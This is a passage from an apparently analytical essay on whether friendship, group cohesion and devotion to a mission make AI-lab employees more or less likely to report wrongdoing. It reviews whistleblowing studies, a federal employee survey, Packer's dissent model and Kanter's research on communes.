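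In most of these experiments, an officer asks the participant a direct question, so she has to lie to protect her friend. An employee at a lab can usually protect hers by doing nothing, which is much easier. The experiments are closer to life at a lab when investigators are already interviewing staff. The crimes in the experiments are also obvious, whereas a researcher who thinks her friend's safety tests were too easy has to decide whether he did anything wrong before she can decide whether to report it.

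Warren's main caution is that participants were predicting their own behavior, and the researchers suspected that people would protect their loved ones even more readily in real life. Two studies of actual behavior also found that loyalty suppresses reporting. In *The Whistleblower's Dilemma in Young Children*, when the wrong was mild, children told on members of their own group and another group at equally high rates. When it was severe, they were less likely to tell on their own group than on the other. J. L. Pershing found in 2003 that 30% of midshipmen at the US Naval Academy did not report honor code violations they had witnessed, because of loyalty to their peers. Children and midshipmen are not much like AI researchers, although the midshipmen live, eat and train together.

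### Confronting the friend instead

People who don't report a friend may still hold him to account themselves. In *The Relational Nature of Punishment*, Tepe and Faber (2026) asked 2,170 people across five experiments how they would respond if someone wronged a third person. When the offender was close to them, participants wanted the authorities to punish him less, but they were more likely to confront him and punish him themselves. The effect was stronger in closer relationships and appeared for both minor and serious wrongs. Participants blamed themselves as well as the offender. A researcher who feels partly responsible for what her friend did may find it awkward to present herself as a witness against him.

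A private confrontation can be best for everyone. If an engineer tells her friend that he left a failed test out of his report, and he puts it back the same afternoon, a formal complaint would only have caused bad feeling.

Whether people have these conversations is less certain. In *When the Ones We Love Misbehave*, Forbes and Stellar (2022) found that participants felt less desire to punish or criticize a wrongdoer who was close to them than one who was a stranger or acquaintance. Their studies included wrongs people remembered and wrongs they recorded day by day. This finding sounds like the opposite of Tepe and Faber's result.

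*Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to reconcile them. Over two weeks, 257 Dutch adults submitted 1,507 reports of behavior they considered immoral or improper. Participants felt less urge to punish people they valued, but were more likely to confront them and less likely to gossip about or avoid them. Someone may confront a friend over a mild annoyance because they will see each other again, yet walk away from a stranger who made them furious.

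In the Dutch reports, participants were less likely to confront an offender when he had more power than they did or when they judged his behavior to be more wrong. In both situations, they gossiped about him and avoided him more. A private word is therefore probably a good remedy for a small lapse between equals at a lab, but a poor one for a serious lapse by a friend who is also a senior manager.

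Confronting a friend can also make it harder to report him later. Suppose a researcher tells her friend that his tests were dishonest, and he refuses to fix them. If someone then reports him through an anonymous channel, he will probably guess that it was her. An employee who wants to stay anonymous would have to report a friend without talking to him first, which is what the friend would find hardest to forgive.

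### Close to the offender, or close to the group

*Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of what makes people intend to report wrongdoing. All six studies that looked at closeness to the wrongdoer found that it made people less willing to report. Three of the four that looked at group cohesion found that it made people more willing. All 11 studies of social support found that people with more of it were more willing to report.

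These seemingly contradictory results fit together if the effect of a close tie on reporting depends on whom the tie is with. A witness who is close to the wrongdoer has someone to protect, whereas ties to other people give her support if she reports.

The review can't establish this by itself. Nicholls and colleagues counted the direction of each study's result rather than combining effect sizes, so a small study of athletes counts as much as a large one of accountants. In 117 of the 217 studies, participants responded to made-up scenarios, and only 30 studies asked about past events. Only four studies examined cohesion, and one of them found the opposite.

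The review also found that, in five studies that considered rank, people were less willing to report a superior than someone at their own level or below. One study in the review found that incentives to report had no effect when the witness had a close relationship with the wrongdoer. If that holds at labs, the large rewards that Beri and Baker recommend would work least well where friendship is the main obstacle to reporting.

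### Witnesses in the US government

Bergemann and Aven (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, directly tested whether the effect of a close group depends on who did the wrong. They used a survey that the US Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal agency, sent to 71,970 government employees in 2010. The Board received 42,020 usable replies from 24 departments and agencies and published its own findings in *Blowing The Whistle* (2011).

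About 9% of respondents said that in the past year they had personally observed, or obtained direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency. Unlike Beri and Baker's set of famous cases, this group includes many witnesses who stayed silent.

Bergemann and Aven counted a witness as having reported only if she told someone with the authority to act, such as a supervisor, an inspector general or the police. A witness who told nobody, or only family and friends, counted as silent. They left out the 13% who had told only co-workers or chosen "other", because they couldn't tell whether the people told had any authority. That group is relevant here because telling only a work friend is one of the main ways that ties could keep a concern from reaching someone who can act on it. The results were similar when they counted the whole group as silent.

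This left 2,901 witnesses, 54% of whom had reported what they saw. In 51% of cases, at least one wrongdoer belonged to the witness's own work group, meaning the people under the same direct supervisor. Bergemann and Aven measured cohesion by how strongly the witness agreed, on a five-point scale, that "a spirit of cooperation and teamwork exists in my work unit". They then estimated the chance that a witness would report:

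| Wrongdoer | Least cohesive groups | Most cohesive groups |
|---|---|---|
| In the witness's work group | 61% | 48% |
| Outside the witness's work group | 42% | 59% |

Witnesses in close groups were less likely to report fellow members and more likely to report outsiders. Bergemann and Aven attribute the lower reporting of members to loyalty and a wish to protect the group's reputation. They think these witnesses report outsiders more because they expect their colleagues to believe them, back them up and protect them from retaliation. Close groups may also dislike outsiders more, in which case some of the extra reports could be unfair.

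The two effects almost cancel out. If the wrongdoer belongs to the witness's group in 51% of cases at every level of cohesion, the overall chance of a report is about 52% in the least cohesive groups and 53% in the most cohesive ones. In this sample, close ties changed whom people reported but hardly changed how often they reported. Close ties would reduce overall reporting at an organization where most of the wrongdoing happened within close groups, and increase it where most of the wrongdoing happened elsewhere.

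The table also shows, surprisingly, that witnesses in groups with little team spirit reported their own colleagues much more often than they reported outsiders. Bergemann and Aven suggest that some of these reports may have been revenge. Part of the 13-point drop for insiders may therefore reflect less hostility rather than more friendship, and the study can't separate the two. For a lab, comparing friends with colleagues who are polite but distant would be more useful.

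### How well the result holds up

Witnesses answered the question about teamwork after they had decided whether to report, so low cohesion could be a result of reporting rather than a cause. A group might well have become less friendly to a member who had turned in a colleague. Bergemann and Aven checked this by leaving out everyone who said that co-workers or managers had reacted to the report, including those whose managers gave them credit for it. They also repeated the analysis without whistleblowers whom others had identified as the source, since colleagues can't resent someone for a report they don't know she made. The pattern held in both analyses.

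The result also held after Bergemann and Aven controlled for the type, frequency and cost of the wrongdoing. Witnesses were more likely to report frequent and expensive wrongs. One of the survey's ten types was tolerating a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, a phrase also used in the proposed AI whistleblower law. Bergemann and Aven did not report separate results for that type, but the survey data are public, so someone could work them out.

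In the survey, 33,755 employees also answered hypothetical questions about how likely they would be to report a co-worker in their group and a federal employee outside it. Going from the least to the most cohesive group changed their answers in the expected directions, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Employees' predictions seem to have shown much less of the pattern than their accounts of what they had done, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable. This difference is a reason to be careful with the large literature on intentions to report, and the hypothetical questions here may have understated the effect of ties.

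To get better evidence of cause and effect, Bergemann and Aven ran an experiment with employed Americans recruited online, and analyzed answers from 294 of them. Participants imagined working on a product team. Some read that they got along extremely well with their teammates and enjoyed spending time with them outside work. Others read that their teammates were competitive and unfriendly and gossiped behind their backs. All participants then imagined seeing Jaime, a member of either their team or another one, packing expensive product samples into his bag to take home, against company policy.

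People on the friendly team were less willing to report Jaime if he was a teammate and more willing if he wasn't. Participants were randomly assigned to read different versions, so the descriptions must have caused the difference. The effect was clearer for teammates than for outsiders, where it was only narrowly statistically significant. The experiment has the same problem with enemies as the survey, because the unfriendly team was so unpleasant that some participants may have welcomed a reason to get Jaime into trouble. The scenario also involved the theft of a few samples, which has little in common with a risk to the public.

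Several other limits matter for AI labs. Team spirit is a weak stand-in for friendship, since employers assign people to work groups while friends choose each other. The survey also did not ask whether anyone lived with or was married to a colleague. Most whistleblowers report internally, so the results probably apply better to a complaint to a manager than to a call to a journalist. Bergemann and Aven also could not see what happened informally. If a close group made a member repay the money he took and nobody filed a report, the survey would record only the lack of a report.

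Finally, people can report only what they recognize as wrong. Bergemann and Aven expect members of close groups to be slowest to recognize each other's wrongdoing. Someone who had convinced herself that a friend's expense claims were normal would have answered that she had seen no wrongdoing, so she would not be among the 2,901 witnesses. The true effect of close ties on reporting friends could therefore be larger than 13 points.

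### A teammate, an executive or a rival

Suppose a researcher on a small testing team at a lab discovers that a teammate, who is also a good friend, has left several failed runs out of a safety report. The studies suggest that she will talk to him first, and that she is less likely to report him formally than if they barely knew each other. But she might still report him, since even in the most cohesive federal work groups, nearly half of the witnesses reported a member of their own group. Her position is probably hardest if he tells her that their manager, whom she also likes, asked him to leave out the runs.

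If an executive she has never met made the decision, her friends on the team can help by checking her account and confirming it when she complains. But an executive can damage the careers of the whole team, and the review found that people are less willing to report superiors. Bergemann and Aven's outsiders were any federal employees outside the witness's group, and many of them presumably had no power over her. The Merit Systems Protection Board also asked employees how likely they would be to report a higher-level supervisor or a political appointee, but Bergemann and Aven used those answers only to estimate each person's general willingness to report. The data are public, so anyone could use them to find out whether people in close groups are also more willing to report powerful people.

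The founding of Anthropic fits the pattern for outsiders fairly well, since Dario Amodei's circle at OpenAI objected to the conduct of Sam Altman, who was not part of that circle. There is little public evidence about how the circle dealt with its own members' mistakes.

Who counts as an outsider changes as a company grows. A co-founder who once ate lunch with junior researchers becomes a stranger to most of the staff, so a close team of recent hires would probably be more willing to report him. But his fellow founders, relatives and oldest colleagues see his decisions first. They would have the best evidence of wrongdoing and the strongest reasons not to report it, while the recent hires would know much less.

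It is harder to say how people respond to wrongdoing at a rival company, because Bergemann and Aven left out 201 cases in which the wrongdoing took place outside the government. An employee would seem to risk little by telling the public about a competitor, since her colleagues and employer may both be pleased, but that gives outsiders good reason to discount what she says. She is also unlikely to have direct evidence unless a friend at the other company gave it to her, and then she can't use it without endangering the friend. People in AI safety often have friends at several labs, so they may see some employees of rival companies as insiders.

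Many of the most serious concerns about labs involve more than one responsible person. If a researcher believes her lab should not release its newest model, the people responsible include the executives who approved it and probably most of her friends, who built it. Bergemann and Aven treated a case as internal whenever any member of the witness's group took part, so an objection to the release would most resemble the case in which ties reduce reporting. But the evidence is weakest for such decisions, because only 4% of their respondents described wrongdoing both inside and outside the group, and they couldn't distinguish wrongs committed for the organization's benefit from wrongs against it, such as theft.

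### Ten witnesses

Small changes in each person's willingness to speak can greatly change the chance that outsiders find out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten employees know their lab has hidden a dangerous test result, and each has a 5% chance of telling a regulator. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one report is about 40%.

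Now suppose a friend of all ten hid the result, and this lowers each person's chance of reporting it to 2%. The chance of at least one report falls to about 18%. If an outsider hid it instead, and support from friends raises each person's chance to 8%, the chance of at least one report is about 57%.

The ten may also influence each other. In the extreme case, they talk it over and either all report or all stay silent. If there is a 5% chance that they decide to report, the regulator has only a 5% chance of hearing about the problem, compared with 40% when they decided separately, even though each person is just as likely to report as before. The regulator still receives half a report on average (10 × 0.05), but the close group sends either ten reports or none. If the ten formed two circles of five, and each circle decided as one, independently of the other, with the same 5% chance of reporting,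 the regulator's chance of hearing would be about 10%.

The close group would have to decide to report 40% of the time to match the independent witnesses. That could happen, because friends who compare evidence may become more confident and braver than any of them would be alone. People who think ties help dissent are in effect assuming that this happens often enough to make up for the loss of independence.

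Acting together helps if one report isn't enough. Suppose the regulator will investigate only when at least three employees confirm the story. If ten independent witnesses each have a 5% chance of reporting, the chance of three or more reports is only about 1%. For the close group, it is still 5%. A close group may therefore be better at proving a case, even though independent witnesses are better at raising an alarm.

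Friends also tell each other things, so more people in a close group may know about a wrong. If gossip raises the number who know from 10 to 20, and loyalty cuts each person's chance of reporting from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of at least one report is again about 40%, provided they still decide independently. If a lab kept its teams apart to prevent groupthink, fewer people might notice problems. Bergemann and Aven recommend more contact between close groups, which should help people who aren't friends of the person responsible learn of more problems.

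These differences matter mainly when reporting is rare. Among ten witnesses who decide independently, at least one would almost certainly report the wrong, whether each reports at the 48% rate for insiders in the most cohesive federal groups or at 61%. Lab staff may well raise concerns with their managers at similar rates. They presumably go to regulators or journalists far less often, so close ties could greatly affect what the public learns even if they hardly affect what managers hear.

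### What a survey of lab staff would need

A survey modeled on the Merit Systems Protection Board's would do much to show whether reporting depends on who did the wrong. It would ask lab employees whether they had seen something in the past year that they considered dangerous or dishonest, even if it was lawful. Those who had would say whether the person responsible was on their team, elsewhere in the company or in charge of them, and whether that person was a friend, a housemate or a relative. They would also say whom they told and whether anyone fixed the problem. The last question would help distinguish friends who handled the problem privately from those who covered it up.

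If personal ties silence people, employees with many friends at work should report less wrongdoing than other employees do, no matter who did it. If the pattern from the federal government holds, they should report their friends less and other people more. If money and contracts matter most, friendship should make little difference among employees with similar shareholdings and the same legal terms. The survey would therefore have to ask about shareholdings and legal terms too.

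A survey of one lab would probably be too small. If 58% of a company's 5,000 employees replied, the same rate as in the federal survey, and 9% of them had witnessed wrongdoing, there would be about 260 witnesses. If half of the cases involved someone on the witness's own team, and half of those witnesses belonged to close teams, there would be about 65 witnesses from close teams and 65 from other teams. A difference of 13 percentage points between the two groups would be about eight people, which could easily be chance. Several labs would need to ask the same questions, or one lab would need to repeat them for several years.

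The Board's survey was anonymous and voluntary. An outside body would probably have to run a survey at the labs on the same terms, because an employee protecting a friend is unlikely to say so on a form that her managers or the friend's might read.

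## Whether a shared mission makes staff speak or excuse

Lab staff are often committed to a shared mission as well as to one another. A researcher who joined a lab to help prevent a catastrophe has a strong reason to object if she comes to think the lab is making one more likely. She also has a reason to excuse much of what the lab does if she thinks its rivals would do worse.

The evidence comes from online workers, federal employees and students. Most of it concerns loyalty to people or organizations, so applying it to a shared mission requires some care.

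### Fairness against loyalty

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, ran five studies on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, 83 people answered questions about whether they valued fairness or loyalty more, then rated how likely they would be to report seven offenses, from taking $1 out of a restaurant's tip jar to fatally stabbing a shop owner. People who favored fairness were more willing to report, but the correlation was a modest 0.28, which means the difference in values accounted for about 8% of the variation in willingness to report.

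The next two studies tested whether writing about fairness or loyalty would change people's answers. In the first, Waytz and colleagues asked 142 people to write three short essays on the importance of one or the other. On a seven-point scale, willingness to report averaged 4.98 among the fairness writers and 4.47 among the loyalty writers, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. In the second, 151 other people did the same but believed that the essays belonged to a separate study, and the difference was 0.36 standard deviations. In the first study, the essays made a large difference when the offender was a family member (4.44 against 3.56) and almost none when the offender was a stranger.

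Another 135 people recalled a real occasion when they had or hadn't reported someone they knew. Those who had reported rated fairness 7.98 out of 10 as a reason and loyalty 4.72, while those who hadn't reported gave loyalty 7.55 and fairness 4.51. However, people explaining themselves afterward may choose a flattering reason, so some who cited loyalty may have kept quiet out of fear.

In the last study, 157 people wrote about either fairness or loyalty among workers on the site, then saw some very careless work, supposedly by the previous participant. Those who wrote about fairness were 0.37 standard deviations more willing to say that he had broken the rules and to recommend blocking him from future studies. This was the most realistic of the five studies because participants believed they were affecting a real person's income, but they had nothing of their own to lose.

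If a few minutes of essay writing can shift people's answers this much, a manager who opens a meeting by praising the team's loyalty may have a similar effect. The results apply best to an employee whose friend has cut corners, because the essays had the most effect when the person who might be reported was close to the participant. They are weaker evidence about an employee who thinks the whole company has gone wrong. Waytz and colleagues suggest that organizations could encourage reporting by presenting it as a "larger loyalty" to society. Frontier labs already tell their staff that they work for humanity, so an employee may feel this larger loyalty and still think they should honor it by protecting the company.

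### Federal employees who care about the public

*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) studied the question in real workplaces, using the survey of 42,020 federal employees that Bergemann and Aven later used to study close work groups. The main test compared 1,764 witnesses who told someone with authority with 1,312 who told nobody. Dungan and colleagues grouped the survey questions into 14 factors and estimated the effect of each with the others held constant. The table shows how the odds of reporting changed when some of those factors rose by one point on a four- or five-point scale.

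| Factor | Change in odds of reporting |
|---|---|
| Concern for others | +32% |
| Understanding of the agencies that handle reports | +16% |
| Fairness of the organization | +13% |
| Fear of reprisal | no detectable change |
| Loyalty | −12% |
| Importance of confidentiality and protection | −15% |
| Doubts about the proof or seriousness | −17% |

About 57% of these witnesses had reported. For a witness with a 57% chance of reporting, one more point of concern for others would raise that chance to about 64%, one more point of loyalty would lower it to about 54%, and one more point of both would raise it to about 61%.

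The "concern for others" questions covered, for example, whether people cared more about making a difference in society than about personal achievements, and whether they would defend others' rights even if they were ridiculed for it. Anthropic's culture interviews seem to test for much the same qualities. This is the best evidence that labs hiring idealists will get staff who speak up. But the "loyalty" questions covered how much people would worry about harming the organization's reputation or their relationships with co-workers, and an idealist who believes in her lab may score high on those too.

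One of the five questions about concern for others was whether the employee was prepared to make enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency. Dungan and colleagues acknowledged that a yes could reflect loyalty, but they kept the question because people's answers to it tended to match their answers about public service. Federal employees apparently saw little conflict between serving the agency and serving the public. Because the score combines the two, it can't show what employees do when they see a conflict between them.

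Cause and effect are as uncertain here as in Bergemann and Aven's study. People who have already reported a colleague may like to think they did it for the good of society, and those who didn't suffer for it may have become less afraid, which could help explain why fear of reprisal made no difference. When the analysis controlled for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost, concern for others still predicted reporting, but the effect of loyalty became marginal.

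In a second study, 150 employed Americans answered one question on each factor before they knew the study was about whistleblowing. They then said how likely they would be to report unethical behavior at their own workplace. Only concern for others and loyalty predicted this stated likelihood. The participants ranked these two factors ninth and eleventh out of 14 in importance, and thought reprisals and protection from reprisals mattered much more. But their answers about reporting were predictions of their own behavior, which people often predict badly.

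Neither moral concern predicted whether witnesses reported outside the organization. Of those who reported, 1,405 used only internal channels and 359 went outside at some point. The odds of reporting only internally rose by 17% with each extra point they gave the organization for fairness, and by 12% with each extra point for how well it had taught them about reporting. If labs are similar, fair treatment and good training would lead staff to take more complaints to managers and fewer to journalists, however devoted they are to the mission.

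### A narrow loyalty and a wider one

Some whistleblowers describe their choice as a conflict between two loyalties rather than between fairness and loyalty. In 2020 Sophie Zhang, whom Facebook had recently fired, leaked a memo alleging that the company had let politicians misuse its platform. She said she had been "caught between my loyalties to the company" and to the world as a whole. *Conflicting Loyalties* (van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto, 2025) argues that many whistleblowers face this kind of choice. The world is a more abstract thing to be loyal to than a colleague, so the paper predicts that people who care about loyalty will report more when they think abstractly, in terms of goals rather than details.

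In their first study, 393 online workers chose between abstract and concrete descriptions of everyday tasks, such as "identifying trends" or "comparing numbers" for analyzing a dataset. The workers then wrote about either loyalty or fairness and judged survey answers by a supposed fellow worker who had plainly lied. Abstract thinkers were more willing than concrete thinkers to expose him if they had written about loyalty, but abstract thinking made no clear difference among those who had written about fairness. The overall pattern was statistically significant but explained only about 2% of the variation.

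In the second study, Van Houwelingen and colleagues tried to prompt abstract thinking by making the offense seem distant. They told 192 people that a fellow worker had done careless work either 24 hours or 12 months earlier. People who had written about loyalty were more willing to say he had broken the rules when the offense was a year old (5.09 out of 7, against 4.44). People who had written about fairness were less willing when it was a year old (4.76 against 5.41), which the researchers had not predicted. They used a lenient one-sided test for the loyalty result, which would not have been significant on the usual two-sided test.

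A third study, of 355 people, found that abstract thinkers identified slightly more with all humanity. Among participants who valued loyalty highly, those who identified with humanity approved more of whistleblowing. This fits the theory, but the links were weak and the study can't show what caused them.

Lab staff hear a lot of abstract talk. 赵 writes in *他预言AI将毁灭人类，却仍在全力建造它*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that Amodei's company-wide meetings deal with the direction of civilization rather than product plans. If van Houwelingen's theory is right, such talk should help staff put the world before their colleagues.

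That prediction assumes that reporting benefits the world. Van Houwelingen and colleagues expect the effect to reverse when a report would help a small group at the expense of a larger one, but they haven't tested this. Suppose a lab hides the fact that its model gave 20 people dangerous medical advice. An employee who thinks the lab is humanity's best hope may weigh those 20 people against everyone alive and see the big picture as a reason to stay quiet.

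### Members who dissent because they care

The psychologist Dominic Packer has a more optimistic account of devotion. Psychologists had generally found that people who identify strongly with a group, seeing it as part of who they are, follow its norms more closely than other members do. In *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (Packer, 2008), he proposed the normative conflict model, in which these same people will challenge a norm when it conflicts with some better standard, especially if they think the norm harms the group.

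The model also distinguishes dissent from disengagement. Suppose two researchers both think their lab's testing has become sloppy. The one who feels she belongs there writes a memo because she wants the lab to improve. The other, who thinks of it as just a job, says nothing and updates his résumé. Group Processes Lab's *Research Program*, Packer's description of his work, notes that other members often treat a dissenter with suspicion or punish her. Only someone who cares about the group has much reason to accept that treatment.

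In *Loyal Deviance*, Packer and Chasteen (2010) tested the model in four studies. In one, students thought about the harm heavy drinking might do at their university, and those who identified most with the university were the most willing to voice concern about it. In the experiments, strongly identified members showed this willingness when they thought about harm to the group, but not when they thought about harm to individuals from the same norm. The last study measured opinions people actually expressed in what they believed was an online chat room.

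*Loyal rebels?* (Dahling and Gutworth, 2017) reports that other researchers have found the pattern elsewhere. Players in a university soccer league who were attached to their team spoke up more when the team had set itself unambitious goals. Committed Republicans were more willing to defend the Affordable Care Act to other Republicans if they saw a conflict with a better standard and were anxious about the party's future.

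Dahling and Gutworth then tested the model on employed students and working adults. They measured "constructive deviance", or breaking a rule to help the organization or the people it serves. For example, a waiter might accept an expired gift certificate to keep a regular customer. Attachment to the employer went with more of this rule-breaking only among people who felt that the rules conflicted with something better or, in the study of working adults, who felt uncomfortable about it. Bending a rule for a customer is a much smaller step than opposing a chief executive, but the finding suggests that the model applies to people who have jobs to lose.

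The model assumes that members have already noticed a harmful norm. *The Role of Emotions and Group Identification in Decision to Dissent* (Bükün, 2021) studied this earlier step among 362 employees and 282 students of a Turkish university. Bükün expected strongly attached members to be especially likely to disagree inwardly with norms that hurt the university's image, such as plagiarism. Participants did disagree more with norms that threatened its image, but attachment didn't significantly strengthen the link. Devoted members may therefore be no better than others at recognizing a problem, even if they are more willing to speak up once they recognize it.

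Packer's model gives some reason to expect internal dissent at a lab, at least from someone who thinks a release would harm what the lab stands for. It is less informative about disclosure, since most of the tests involved members speaking to other members. Disclosure also depends on which group an employee identifies with. Someone who identifies with the company may want to correct it quietly and protect its name, while someone who identifies with the wider field of AI safety may think a public warning helps her group. Both could regard themselves as loyal, though *Redefining Loyalty* (2026) raises the possibility that some dissenters reject loyalty and see themselves as disloyal on principle.

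The model predicts that staff with no strong attachment will mostly ignore a safety problem or leave without comment. Landymore reported that Amodei worries new hires aren't there for the mission. If Amodei is right, the model predicts that more of them would respond this way.

### Why a careful company must stay at the frontier

An employee can be devoted to safety, notice something alarming and still conclude that she should protect the company. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

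1. Advanced AI could destroy humanity or make it far better off.
2. Somebody will build it soon, whatever any one company does.
3. The outcome depends partly on how careful the leading companies are, because they study the most capable models first and have the most influence over governments and competitors.
4. A careful company therefore does more good at the frontier than it would by dropping out.
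5. Staying there takes a great deal of money, computing power and talent, and the company can attract these only if its products and reputation are good.
6. So anything that seriously damages the company makes a catastrophe more likely.

The first five steps are a case for building AI. The sixth implies that a disclosure that would embarrass the company could also harm humanity.

Several of these steps appear in statements by leaders and staff. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". He has put the chance that it ends very badly at 25%, and according to 赵 he sees continuing to build as the only way to stop things from getting worse. The former Anthropic employee in Slashdot's extracts from The Washington Post said colleagues thought it "responsible to acquire more power". That is one person's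 paraphrase, but it is close to the fourth and fifth steps.

OpenAI gave much the same reasoning in its 2018 charter, before Anthropic existed. It wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocating for policy and safety would not be enough. In November 2023, staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign. They complained, among other things, that the directors had said allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A nonprofit board whose duty was to humanity could reasonably have held that view. Many of the signatories evidently found it outrageous, perhaps because they could no longer imagine the mission without the company or because they were about to sell their shares.

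An example shows why the argument is so powerful. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone at 20% if her lab leads and 25% if a rival does, and thinks each is equally likely to lead. The overall chance is then 22.5%. If exposing an accident that injured 20 people would cut her lab's chance of leading from 50% to 48%, the overall chance of catastrophe would rise to 22.6%. With 8 billion people alive, that increase amounts to 8 million expected deaths, so keeping quiet about the 20 injuries can begin to seem humane to her.

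But suppose the exposure also makes her lab more careful, and the risk if it leads falls from 20% to 19.5%. The overall chance then drops to about 22.4%, so by the same reasoning she should speak. Nobody can estimate such figures to within half a percentage point. She can get either answer by adjusting her guesses slightly, and her friendships, salary and shares all give her reasons to prefer silence.

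The argument has other weaknesses. Staff at several labs can each believe that their own lab is the most careful, but most of them must be wrong. Every company that joins the race because it expects someone else to build the technology anyway makes it more likely that someone will. And the sixth step doesn't follow if a disclosure leads governments to impose the same rules on every lab, because the company that told the truth would not fall behind.

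In a later paper from Group Processes Lab, Packer found that strongly identified members criticize their group less in settings that pit it against another group. According to 赵, a person who was often in contact with Anthropic's founders in the early days told reporters that fear of Sam Altman held the group together and became a rallying cry. If staff still see the company as united against a rival, an internal critic can seem to be helping that rival even when she agrees with her colleagues about everything else.

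### The mission as a written standard

A mission can also give staff something to quote. Just before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amodei promised in a speech that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems". He said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control, according to Slashdot's extracts from the Post. An engineer who thinks a release is rushed can then ask why the schedule doesn't match what the chief executive told the public, without having to persuade anyone that caution matters. At most software companies, she could appeal only to the law and her own opinion.

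OpenAI's charter went further, promising that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. An employee could cite that promise to argue against the idea that the company must win at all costs.

These standards are useful only to the extent that they are specific. "Confidence" that a system is safe is a judgment, usually made by the people who want to release the model. If Amodei is confident and a junior engineer is not, the pledge doesn't settle who is right. Staff could much more easily enforce a promise to give outside testers 30 days with every model, since anyone could check the dates to see whether the company had kept it.

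Amodei's time at OpenAI is a good example of a mission producing dissent. According to 凤凰网, his safety team worried before GPT-3's training began that the model might reach artificial general intelligence, and this delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by several months. GPT-3 came nowhere near that level, and a former OpenAI executive later compared the team to a priesthood. Colleagues who remembered the false alarm may have taken the team's next warning less seriously.

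The same belief in danger led Amodei to restrict information. He pushed for reviews of whether publishing research could be hazardous, and he made much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private while OpenAI was still encouraging staff to share their work. People who think AI is as dangerous as a weapon have an honest reason for secrecy that employees of an accounting software company don't have. Someone who accepts that reason may object fiercely in a meeting but think it irresponsible to tell a journalist what the meeting was about.

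Staff can talk about the dangers of AI in general without dissenting. In 2026 Anthropic ran a television advertisement during the World Cup that opened with bleak images, including a row of gravestones. An employee who warns that AI might kill everyone is repeating the company's message, and she dissents only if she adds that Anthropic is making that more likely. In his essay, Amodei also criticizes people who call for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, so an employee who wants to halt a training run might worry that he would see her as one of them.

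### Telling the two effects apart

Counting objections wouldn't show whether devotion to the mission makes staff speak up or excuse their lab's conduct, because the two effects can cancel out. Suppose 100 devoted employees and 100 others learn that their lab has shortened its safety tests. Among the devoted, 40 consider this a betrayal and 60% of those object, which makes 24 objections. Among the others, 80 consider it a betrayal but only 30% of those object, which also makes 24. In this example, devotion halves the number of people who consider the change a betrayal and doubles the chance that each of them objects.

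Researchers would therefore have to measure whether people think the company did wrong separately from what they do about it. They would also need to separate attachment to the mission from attachment to the company, for instance by asking whether an employee would be content if the company failed and the mission still succeeded. Resignations are too crude a measure because colleagues who publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon and stayed at Anthropic might have stayed to change the company or because they had forgiven it.

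To test for excuses directly, researchers could describe a safety lapse to lab employees, telling a random half that it happened at their own lab and the rest that it happened at a competitor. If devoted staff judge the lapse more leniently when it is their own lab's, and this difference is much smaller among other staff, then devotion is producing excuses. Each version would need about 120 people to detect a difference as large as the one in the second of Waytz's essay studies. Comparing devoted staff with other staff reliably would take several times as many, so more than one lab would probably have to take part.

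The federal survey's public data could help sooner. A researcher could separate the question about sacrifices for the agency from those about serving society, and check whether witnesses who were devoted to the agency but cared less about the public kept quiet more often.

A lab could also collect evidence on itself with almost no effort. Before training a model, it could ask staff to write down privately which test results would make them oppose its release. If the results then turned out that bad and the most devoted employees no longer objected, the lab would know they were making excuses for it.

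## What communes and high-commitment companies show

Communes have asked their members for far more devotion than any AI lab has, and some left good records. If living together and sharing beliefs makes people keep quiet, quarrel or leave, the effect should be easier to see in communes.

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 American communes founded between 1780 and 1860. Nine lasted at least 25 years, which she counted as success. In *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968), she described three kinds of commitment. Members may stay because they would lose too much by leaving, because they are attached to one another, or because they accept the group's rules as right. Two practices support each kind, and the communes that used these practices generally lasted longer.

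| Practice | What it supports | Example | Closest counterpart at a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice: giving up something valuable | Staying | Shakers gave up sex | Weak, since staff are very well paid |
| Investment: putting in what you can't get back | Staying | The Harmony Society burned its record of what each family had contributed | Unvested shares |
| Renunciation: giving up competing relationships | Attachment | Shaker husbands and wives lived apart | None |
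| Communion: sharing work, meals and rituals | Attachment | Amana families ate in shared kitchens | Company meals and talks, group houses |
| Mortification: letting the group judge your private self | Acceptance of rules | New Shakers confessed their sins to an elder | Weak, mostly performance reviews |
| Surrender: deferring to a higher authority | Acceptance of rules | Harmonists accepted their leader, George Rapp, as a prophet | Faith in a founder or a mission, but much weaker |

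Even where communes and AI labs are most alike, they differ a lot. A Harmonist who left after ten years might have had almost nothing to live on, while a researcher who leaves a lab after four years may never need to work again. Vendrov's pledge of equity when he joined Anthropic looks like a sacrifice, but it still left him a third of his shares.

Renunciation matters most for dissent. Kanter noticed that lasting communes tended to discourage exclusive couples, either through celibacy or by sharing sexual partners, because a couple could withdraw into a private world. A couple could also share doubts there. The communes that held people best therefore weakened the kind of tie that lets a lab employee tell her partner or best friend that the project frightens her. Labs leave these ties alone, so in this respect a lab full of couples and old friends is the opposite of a commune, though it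 may look like one from outside.

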